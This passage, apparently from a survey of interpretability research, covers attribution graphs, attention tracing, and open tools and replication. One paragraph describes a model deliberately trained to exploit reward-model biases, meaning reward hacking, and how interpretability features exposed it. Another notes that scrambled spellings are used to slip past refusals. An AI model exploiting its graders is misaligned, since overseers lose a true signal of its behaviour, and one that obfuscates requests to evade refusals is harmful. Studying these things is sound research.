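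*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by the same team on the same day as *Circuit Tracing*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku using the 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the link from Dallas to Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

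In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin", but there are also direct edges from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, taken from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, though some of these needed stronger activations. The swap is good evidence for the route through Texas, since a model relying only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". It doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer.

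The second example is a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model's second line ends with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line began, though they had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. These features also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The same kind of change at any other token had no effect.

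In a random sample of 25 poems, the team activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. This shows that activating a word's features there can shape the whole line. The team found planned words in only about half the poems it examined. In the other half, the CLT may have missed the features or the model may not have planned, so it is unclear whether the model usually plans a word at the line break on its own.

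The third example concerns made-up answers. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declines to answer because the name is unfamiliar. Its "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation with the assistant, so declining seems to be the default. For Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

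This may explain an error the model made without any intervention. When someone asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Contrary to prediction, switching on the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also required much higher values than the features normally have. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

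The case closest to a safety audit used a model that Marks and co-authors had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the automatic judges that score answers during training. The team trained a separate CLT for it, with 10 million features. One feature represented these biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with the assistant, but on only one of them without that formatting. One bias favours poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model's training data described this bias, but nobody had trained the model to write such verses. It often wrote them anyway, and suppressing this feature and related ones cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew what the model had learned, so the case doesn't show that they would have found its goal without that knowledge.

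### Three prompts out of four

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model does. Although this is their rough impression and "satisfying" is a loose standard, it means that readers can't infer from the published examples how well the method will work on a new prompt.

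Some of the failures come from the parts of the model that the CLT didn't learn. Error nodes, which represent these parts, affect later nodes but have no inputs, so a trail that reaches one ends there. In one test, the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so it was impossible to trace where the refusal came from. This is a weakness for safety work, because people who want to get round a model's refusals often use strange text.

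The graphs also leave out inactive features. In the Batkin case, the model answers the question about Jordan because its "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and the team found this only by comparing two prompts. The graphs can't explain why an attention head attends to certain tokens either, since the method fixes the attention patterns in advance.

A larger dictionary explains more of each prompt, but it also makes it harder to see that two prompts use the same mechanism. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the CLT grew.

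Each graph covers one prompt. In principle the virtual weights between features apply to every prompt, so a single map could cover the whole model, but with millions of features sharing the residual stream, many large weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

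V′ᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where V is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j and E is the average over many texts. The strongest connections then made more sense. But the correction can also promote connections with tiny weights, and it hides inhibition, because a feature that always silences another never occurs together with it. The overall map was clear only in narrow areas such as adding two-digit numbers.

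### Does the original model work this way?

A CLT could reproduce the MLP outputs well and still compute them differently from the original model. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT compressed this chain into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid the interaction. If the original model does compute its answer through that interaction, the shorter graph is wrong about it. Ameisen and colleagues measured the benefit of merging layers on a similar prompt, where the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

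Interventions in the original model are meant to settle such questions, but some of them can hardly fail. The researchers changed a feature over a range of layers, held the MLP outputs in that range at the changed values and let the model run on from there. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the weights used to draw the graph. The experiments are more informative about whether the later steps follow and, above all, whether the output changes as predicted. The researchers also usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. The tests therefore confirm the broad direction of the mechanisms but provide little evidence about single edges.

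More systematic tests gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs show fairly well which features influence which others.

They also made the same small changes in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which would leave 36% of the response's squared size unexplained even with the best scaling. The responses diverged considerably more over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine scores, so the CLT's advantage lies mainly in shorter and more complete explanations.

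*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows a similar gap between outputs and mechanisms in image models. It builds circuits from autoencoder features in the residual stream. For one vision transformer, its best circuits scored 94% on reproducing the model's output. They scored 54.5% on a separate measure of how far removing features in one layer lowers the circuit's features in later layers, compared with 35.6% for random circuits.

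### Features that come and go

An attribution graph relies on the assumption that the same features stay active after an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this assumption on TopK autoencoders for two small public Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters.

Suppose the autoencoder keeps the two highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and three features score 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the graph predicts that this feature falls from 3 to 2.8. But 2.8 is now the lowest of the three scores, so the second feature goes to zero and the third rises from zero to 2.9.

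This was common. In five pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When that happened, the features that switched on or off accounted, on average, for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature values.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then selects the highest again. On one pair of autoencoders, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. Yet when Li wrote the predicted feature values back into the model, the margin graph was worse than the ordinary one at predicting the effect on the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that entered and left the selected set implied a larger change in the activations than the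 model had made. Much of the switching may therefore come from the autoencoder's selection rule rather than from the language model.

The result doesn't transfer directly to the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A CLT uses JumpReLU, which also makes a feature's value jump when it crosses its threshold, but one feature switching on doesn't force another off, as it does with TopK. Li also tested one pair of ordinary ReLU autoencoders, where feature values change smoothly at zero. Features often switched on or off there too, but the switching accounted for only 5% of the change. CLTs probably fall between TopK and ReLU autoencoders. An error of 0.739 is still a good reason to distrust detailed predictions from TopK graphs, and recomputing the model exactly was faster than using the margin graph for the numbers of interventions that Li timed.

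Lindsey and colleagues had called the CLT method a stepping stone and thought it quite likely that they would later publish significantly different methods. They warned that if the method found no problem in a model, that would be very weak evidence that the model was safe.

### The cost of a cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how many hours of computing a CLT would need for two of Google's public Gemma 2 models. They assumed an Nvidia H100 processor running at half its full speed.

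| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | About 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | About 3,844 |

Most of this compute goes to writing to many layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, so 2 million features need about 4.6 billion weights to read from it. Each feature writes to 13 or 14 layers on average, which takes another 62 billion weights. At six operations per weight per token, the total is about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the published figure.

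The smaller run requires roughly 1,900 times as much arithmetic as training the 4,096-feature dictionary for the one-layer model of 2023, but at an assumed price of three dollars an hour, it would cost about 630 dollars. The larger run would cost about 11,500. Failed runs and collecting activations would add to this, but a well-funded university group could afford either run.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had six times as many features as the one for Gemma 2 9B and was trained on more than five times as many tokens. If the two models had the same width and depth, training Haiku's CLT would have taken about 32 times as much computation, or some 120,000 H100 hours. Haiku's dimensions are not public, so the true figure could be well above or below this. In any case, only Anthropic's staff could read the model's activations.

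### An idea first, then a team

Anyone who could train a sparse autoencoder in 2023 could also have trained a transcoder, which takes much the same code and data and differs mainly in what it predicts. Two groups built circuits from transcoders in 2024, which suggests that something they both needed had just become available. This was probably the evidence from autumn 2023 that sparse dictionaries give interpretable features, since until then there was little point in replacing neurons with such features. The limiting input was therefore insight rather than compute, and it depended on the previous step. A larger field in 2021 would still have had to discover that sparse dictionaries work before transcoders became useful.

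It is harder to identify what the step from those graphs to the ones of March 2025 waited on. The newer graphs used transcoders that write to several layers, an idea Anthropic's crosscoders had introduced only five months earlier. But Ameisen and colleagues say that per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, would also have given useful insights, so the cross-layer design improved the graphs but wasn't essential. Much of the remaining work was engineering, because training a cross-layer transcoder requires activations from every layer and far more data exchange between processors than training per-layer transcoders does.

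The remaining work was to make the graphs readable. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use on their own and count the interactive interface among their most important additions to earlier work. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, while the whole interpretability team had 18 people during the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Labour and tools therefore seem to have limited progress between 2024 and 2025, while access and compute determined which group could apply the method to a commercial model.

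People still had to interpret the graphs that the finished tools produced. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanism in a successful graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, before any interventions. This part of the work can be split among people about as easily as sorting InceptionV1's neurons could, since each person can read a different graph.

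## Explaining why attention heads look where they do

The attribution graphs of March 2025 hold the attention proportions fixed, so they show what information a head moved between two tokens but not why the head attended there. They cover what the 2021 framework calls OV circuits and leave out the QK circuits. Ameisen and colleagues published cases where this omission did little harm, but they write that it made their graphs "essentially useless" on many other prompts.

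One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has only direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". It leaves out the induction head's matching step. Researchers had already explained that step in two-layer models in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result might count as "a kind of regression".

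A researcher can guess the missing step in induction, but a multiple-choice question is harder. Asked when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues searched by hand and found three features that fire on the correct option. Interventions showed that these features matter, but the researchers could only guess how they steer attention.

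### Credit for pairs of features

In a transcoder, each earlier feature adds its own amount to a later feature's score. An attention score instead depends on two positions at once: the query position i, which the head writes to, and the key position j, which it may read from. If we write the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, with activations a and directions d, the score becomes

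score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ ≈ Σᵤ Σᵥ aᵤ aᵥ (dᵤᵀ W_QK dᵥ)

where u runs over the features at i and v over those at j. (Extra terms for constants and reconstruction errors make the sum exact.) Suppose a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and the bracket equals 0.5. The pair adds 3 to the score, and removing either feature takes away all 3, so the credit belongs to the pair.

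The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. With 10 active features at each position, a head's score for two positions has 100 terms. With 100 features, it has 10,000. In a 20-token prompt, a head can connect 210 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 100 active features per position would give about 300 million terms for that prompt.

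Explaining a token's score also doesn't fully explain the attention it gets, which depends on the other tokens' scores too. A token with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but 50% if the other token also scores 3. To explain why a head attended to one token, researchers may have to explain why it ignored the others.

### Behaviours that several heads share

A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. In attention superposition, the model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads, and each head contributes to several behaviours, much as neurons share features. Anthropic had built a toy model in which two heads implemented five such behaviours.

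The evidence for attention superposition in real language models is fairly good. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders on an 18-layer model. Each of the 100,000 features moves between tokens along its own weighted mixture of a layer's attention patterns. When the team restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same reconstruction error. Some loss was inevitable because the restricted version has less freedom, but its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked apparently unrelated tokens. The team said these results moderately increased their confidence in attention superposition. In another test, an autoencoder trained jointly on two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones, which suggests that attention behaviours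 span layers too.

### Tracing attention in July 2025

Four months after the first graphs, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added the missing explanation of why heads attend where they do, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They calculate the terms of the double sum for a head, which they call QK attributions, and list the largest ones, each with its query feature and key feature.

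Researchers also need to know which heads to examine, and the original graphs couldn't tell them, because each edge adds up every route between its two features. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are 169 routes through two layers and about 138 billion through ten. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and only linking features in adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, and head h contributes

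aₛ aₜ (dₜᵀ Wʰ_OV dₛ) · Aʰᵢⱼ

to the edge from feature s at position j to feature t at position i.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward respond to both general name features and features for names of aunts and uncles. When the team weakened the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" only in the input to these heads' QK circuits, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Other heads had earlier moved "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, because features for a first name matched features for a title that precedes a name. This goes beyond the two-layer models' matching of identical tokens. With "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads combine both kinds of match, because features for "Mary" also match features for the token after "Mary".

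For the question about the war, the important heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features in any context, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The team shifted the model's answer by weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option. Error nodes hide the earlier steps, so it is still unclear how the model works out that 1945 is correct.

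The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism for answering yes-or-no questions. The model outputs "yes" for "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "no" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they don't. The team had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, again without clear evidence that the model computes the sum first.

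These explanations have limits. Without transcoders, links through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study. The method also doesn't automatically find the competing tokens that received less attention. To change the model's behaviour on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the team had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. The labels for heads are also tentative, because a head can behave quite differently on broad text than on a narrow dataset. HeadVis, a tool that Anthropic described in its Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026, partly addresses this problem.

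### Replacing the attention layer

A more ambitious fix is to replace the attention layer itself, as transcoders replace MLP layers. Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried this first, training a layer with many simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. Some of these heads were interpretable, but the results stayed messy, and the team could not solve the training problems.

A group at Fudan University got a similar design, called Lorsa, to work in April 2025. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced each attention layer with thousands of heads, only a few of which are active on any token. Each head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back.

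| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to behaviour that the original model spreads over several heads. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in the Llama replacement carry the first number to the end. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. In automated ratings on Pythia, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as autoencoder features.

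Lorsa simplifies what an attention head moves much more than how its attention pattern is computed. He et al. wanted one-dimensional QK circuits as well, but shrinking them made reconstruction much worse. They kept the original size and had groups of 64 or 128 heads share a QK circuit to save parameters. The replacement layer still has eight times as many parameters as the original, and researchers still have to examine pairs of features to explain its attention.

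The same group later combined Lorsa with transcoders, so that a graph contains interpretable units for both kinds of layer. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that users can make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a public model. For each Lorsa unit, the display lists the query features, key features and query-key pairs that contribute most to its attention. The March graphs had no such list. However, the new graphs describe a substitute for the whole model, so the question of whether the original works the same way now applies to the attention layers too.

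### Making the model itself simpler

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead. They continued training existing models with a gate on every connection between two tokens. Each gate is open with probability σ(qᵢᵀkⱼ), where q and k are the head's query and key vectors and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is within that limit and eases when the loss exceeds it.

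GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, or at most about nine per head in a text of 64 tokens. OLMo-7B, a larger public model, kept 0.44%. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 heads in the original.

The team then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. Explaining 90% of an average graph edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer links between positions in the sparse model than in the original. Finding the links for one graph took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these five heads depended on features for both "opposite" and "large", broadly matching what Kamath and colleagues had found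 for a French version of the prompt.

The paper describes the original loss as preserved, but the limits it used were slightly higher than the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. A more serious limitation is that the resulting circuits belong to the retrained model. They show that a simple mechanism can perform the task, but an auditor who wants to know how an existing model works would still have to study the original. The feature graphs cover only GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo would have taken too much compute.

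### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights instead of the activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. They train the decomposition to need only a few pieces on any input. It should be possible to remove the rest in any combination without changing the output, even when an adversarial search chooses the most damaging one.

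In attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads, so the method doesn't assume that a head is a meaningful unit. The QK circuit becomes a set of interactions between query pieces and key pieces. For example, one query piece is active on verbs such as "is" and interacts with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Bushnaq and colleagues think this may be the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that involve several heads. They demonstrated it on a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, much smaller than the one Kamath and colleagues studied.

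### A known idea without a working design

Elhage and colleagues computed QK tables for pairs of tokens in 2021. Researchers could not do the same for pairs of features, or build the transcoder graphs, until the sparse autoencoders of autumn 2023.

The basic idea was available after 2023. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identified features that GPT-2's heads use to communicate in the indirect-object task. The LessWrong forum post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* used public autoencoders to examine the QK and OV circuits of one layer of Gemma 2. Kamath and colleagues credit two earlier studies with using the same strategy in less depth, and Ameisen and colleagues had already outlined it in March 2025.

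Compute was not the main obstacle either. He et al. trained Lorsa on public models with 800 million tokens per model, a twentieth of what Anthropic used for the largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jermyn et al. attribute the failure of their own replacement layer to the difficulty of running many heads efficiently, the many design choices and the lack of a clear measure for comparing them. The July 2025 method was simpler and used parts the team already had. More people testing designs in parallel would probably have found it sooner, so from 2024 on, a lack of labour seems to have held back progress more than a lack of insight.

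The strongest evidence against this reading is that the problem is still only partly solved. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. The team suspected that attention may not break down into a reasonable number of such units. In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Their method finds the directions in which queries and keys match on a feature, but a person has to choose the feature first. In their toy model, a head with too few dimensions mixed its features together, so superposition can also occur inside the QK circuit.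 If nobody yet knows the right unit for describing attention, this step still partly depends on a new idea.

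## Open models and shared tools outside the laboratories

The Fudan group could build Lorsa without an AI company's permission because anyone can download the weights of Pythia and Llama. People who use Claude or GPT-4 over the internet see only text. To study a language model's internals, an outsider needs the weights, software that can read and change activations while the model runs, and, for most methods since 2023, trained dictionaries or transcoders. Private weights still prevent outsiders from checking the results on Claude, but they delayed few of the ideas, and outsiders lost more time to missing software and dictionaries.

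### Weights, software and snapshots

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in 2019, so everyone could study the same model and repeat the experiments of Wang and colleagues exactly. But ordinary software for running such models makes their activations awkward to access. In 2022, Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published TransformerLens, a free library for recording activations and replacing them with others. It gave outsiders some of the capabilities that Anthropic's staff had in Garcon, and made activation patching easy enough for students to use.

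In April 2023, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Each comes with 154 copies of its weights from different points in training, so outsiders could watch mechanisms form, as Olsson and colleagues had done with Anthropic's private models. After the earliest copies, however, the rest are about 2 billion tokens apart. Only one falls between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens, where Olsson's team saw induction heads appear, so Pythia has the same gap as Anthropic's larger models. Pythia's small models proved more useful for research on autoencoders, because one graphics processor was enough to study them.

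### A dictionary for every layer

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as an online reference for the insides of neural networks, and by March 2024 he and Bloom were presenting it as a platform for research on sparse autoencoders. Visitors can look up a feature, see the texts that activate it, and test it without writing code. Microscope had served a similar purpose for image models.

The site needed dictionaries to display, and Google DeepMind supplied a very large set in August 2024. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 if one counts versions with different sparsity. They cover every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, with separate dictionaries for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and a few layers of the 27-billion model. (Tom Lieberum, the first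 author, is the former master's student who had looked for induction heads in GPT-2.)

The team used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, or at least 6 × 10²² operations. At the speed and price assumed above for cross-layer transcoders, that is about 35,000 hours on an H100 and 105,000 dollars, or some 50 dollars per dictionary on average. The widest dictionaries cost far more and the narrowest far less. A university group could therefore afford to train one dictionary but rarely a complete set, and tracing a circuit requires dictionaries at many layers.

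Storage was a second obstacle. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, because keeping them for 10 to 100 days cost at least ten times less than recomputing them once. Training a single autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. They shuffled activations only within buckets of about a million and suspected, without checking systematically, that a perfect shuffle would hardly help. If they are right, Anthropic could have used a simpler shuffle than the one it built.

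*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that Google later extended the collection to all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers owe much of their independence to the laboratories, because OpenAI, Google and Meta trained the models these researchers use most, apart from Pythia, and Google paid for the largest set of dictionaries.

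### What circuit-tracer computes

Gemma Scope also included one set of transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter model, described in an appendix. Nine months later, these transcoders supplied the features for the first attribution graphs that the public could make. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library circuit-tracer, with a web interface on Neuronpedia. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library during a fellowship at Anthropic, mentored by two researchers who had co-written the original papers.

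*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for computing attribution graphs. Given a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, the library computes a graph for the ten most likely next tokens, or for fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. It then prunes the graph using the method of Ameisen and colleagues. The user can label and group the features in a browser, and can test the graph by setting features to new values.

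A set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it is used to explain. The library therefore keeps most of the decoder weights on disk until they are needed, which allows Gemma 2 2B to fit on the 15-gigabyte GPUs that Google Colab provides for free.

| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
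| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |

The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, which belongs to another developer's copy of the project, has a longer list. It adds cross-layer transcoders for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

As a demonstration, Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Gemma 2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, and its graph contained features for Texas. They multiplied the activations of those features by −4 and raised features for California to ten times their usual value. "Sacramento" then became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. Claude is therefore not the only model that uses the state as an intermediate step, although the intervention again pushed activations far outside their normal range. The check was only partly independent,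 because two of the four authors had also worked on the original.

The paper also gives a good reason to think that a lack of software had held outsiders back. Several libraries could train dictionaries, but only one could find circuits of features, and no open-source work had gone beyond models of 2 billion parameters. Few of the many studies that used dictionaries assembled the features into circuits.

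### How long replication took

| Result | Laboratory paper | Public replication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition | 14 September 2022 | Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI researchers, published with the paper | None |
| Autoencoder on a one-layer model | 4 October 2023 | Nanda, published with the paper | None |
| Autoencoders on a commercial model | 21 May 2024 | Gemma Scope, August 2024, up to 27 billion parameters | Under three months |
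| | | Goodfire's autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters | At least eight months |
| Attribution graphs | 27 March 2025 | circuit-tracer, 29 May 2025 | Nine weeks |

The two zeros make replication look faster than it was, because Anthropic had sent drafts to the people who replicated the work. Conjecture's report on similar toy data took three months. Gemma Scope also fits the comparison poorly, because a project of that size had probably started before Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, and DeepMind is not really an outsider.

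Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research, says in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* that its R1 autoencoders were the first public ones for any model of that scale. DeepSeek released R1 only in January 2025, so the delay before such autoencoders became public was at least eight months. For most of that time, the method was already public, but there was no large open model to use it on and no one willing to pay for the work.

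Nine weeks was a short wait for attribution graphs, which needed new transcoders, code and an interface. Anthropic's help partly explains the speed. Lin (2025) writes in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that the company spent significant time helping other groups implement the method. But EleutherAI published its own implementation at about the same time as circuit-tracer, so outsiders would probably not have waited much longer without that help. Goodfire also trained its own cross-layer transcoders. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports that these transcoders uncovered interesting structure, but with hints that different sparse models may break the same mechanism down differently.

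By August 2025, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had written a joint review of the method. For one part of the review, four teams together trained and compared eleven kinds of transcoder. EleutherAI released training code for people with few graphics processors.

These replications all repeat a method on a different model. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the findings that it plans rhymes and adds numbers by parallel routes depend on the company's own account.

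### Steps that outsiders took first

Two sparse autoencoder studies from outside Anthropic, Conjecture's report and the Pythia study, came before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, Conjecture's by ten months. Lorsa, also developed outside Anthropic, worked where Anthropic's own attempt had not.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least as good as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. They calculated each link between features by multiplying an activation by a fixed factor from the weights. Anthropic's graphs used links of the same form in 2025.

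Nanda and the Pythia group were outsiders only in a loose sense. They had no access to Claude but were in contact with people who did. Nanda had worked on both of Anthropic's attention-head papers and led DeepMind's interpretability team, and the Pythia group included one of Conjecture's authors.

### A trillion parameters overnight

Collecting activations from very large models was long left to the companies that trained them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made it possible for others in November 2025 by publishing the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published on 25 February 2026, describes how Goodfire recorded activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens in one night.

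Goodfire started from SGLang, a free program that serves large models to many users at high speed. Such programs are fast partly because they batch pieces of unrelated texts together and split long texts into chunks, so any saved activations have to be matched back to their words. Goodfire added three stages to do this. The first copies each block of activations to spare memory on the graphics processor, so the model can continue without waiting. The second moves the copy to ordinary memory, and the third sorts the activations back into their original texts and writes them to disk. The team recorded activations only from existing texts, because a model can process those far faster than it can generate new ones.

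Each group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten groups needed about six hours to process 3 billion. That is 480 processor-hours, or roughly $1,400 at $3 an hour. Goodfire says a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The compressed data filled about 33 terabytes, which is plausible because the residual stream of a later Kimi model is 7,168 numbers wide, according to *Metacognitive Steering* (2026). At two bytes per number, 3 billion vectors of that width fill 43 terabytes before compression.

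Goodfire then trained an autoencoder on the data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning. The company's account is good evidence that a start-up can collect the data, but weak evidence of the autoencoder's quality, because it gives no reconstruction error, share of dead features or interpretability ratings. Goodfire's staff also demonstrated the steering live in an interview with Latent Space, but this is not independent evidence.

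Nobody seems to have repeated the overnight run, but others have confirmed that people outside Moonshot can work with the internals of such a model. The post *vLLM-Lens* presents a tool, released on the UK government's GitHub account, that ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5. The run took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 H100 processors, or a little over an hour of processor time. *Metacognitive Steering* also compares residual-stream activations across the 61 layers of Kimi 2.6.

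These projects read or steer the residual stream, whereas attribution graphs require transcoders for every MLP layer. Public sets of these transcoders exist only for open models with under 30 billion parameters. Circuit tracing was once limited by access to models, but is increasingly limited by the cost of training their transcoders.

### Does the research need the largest models?

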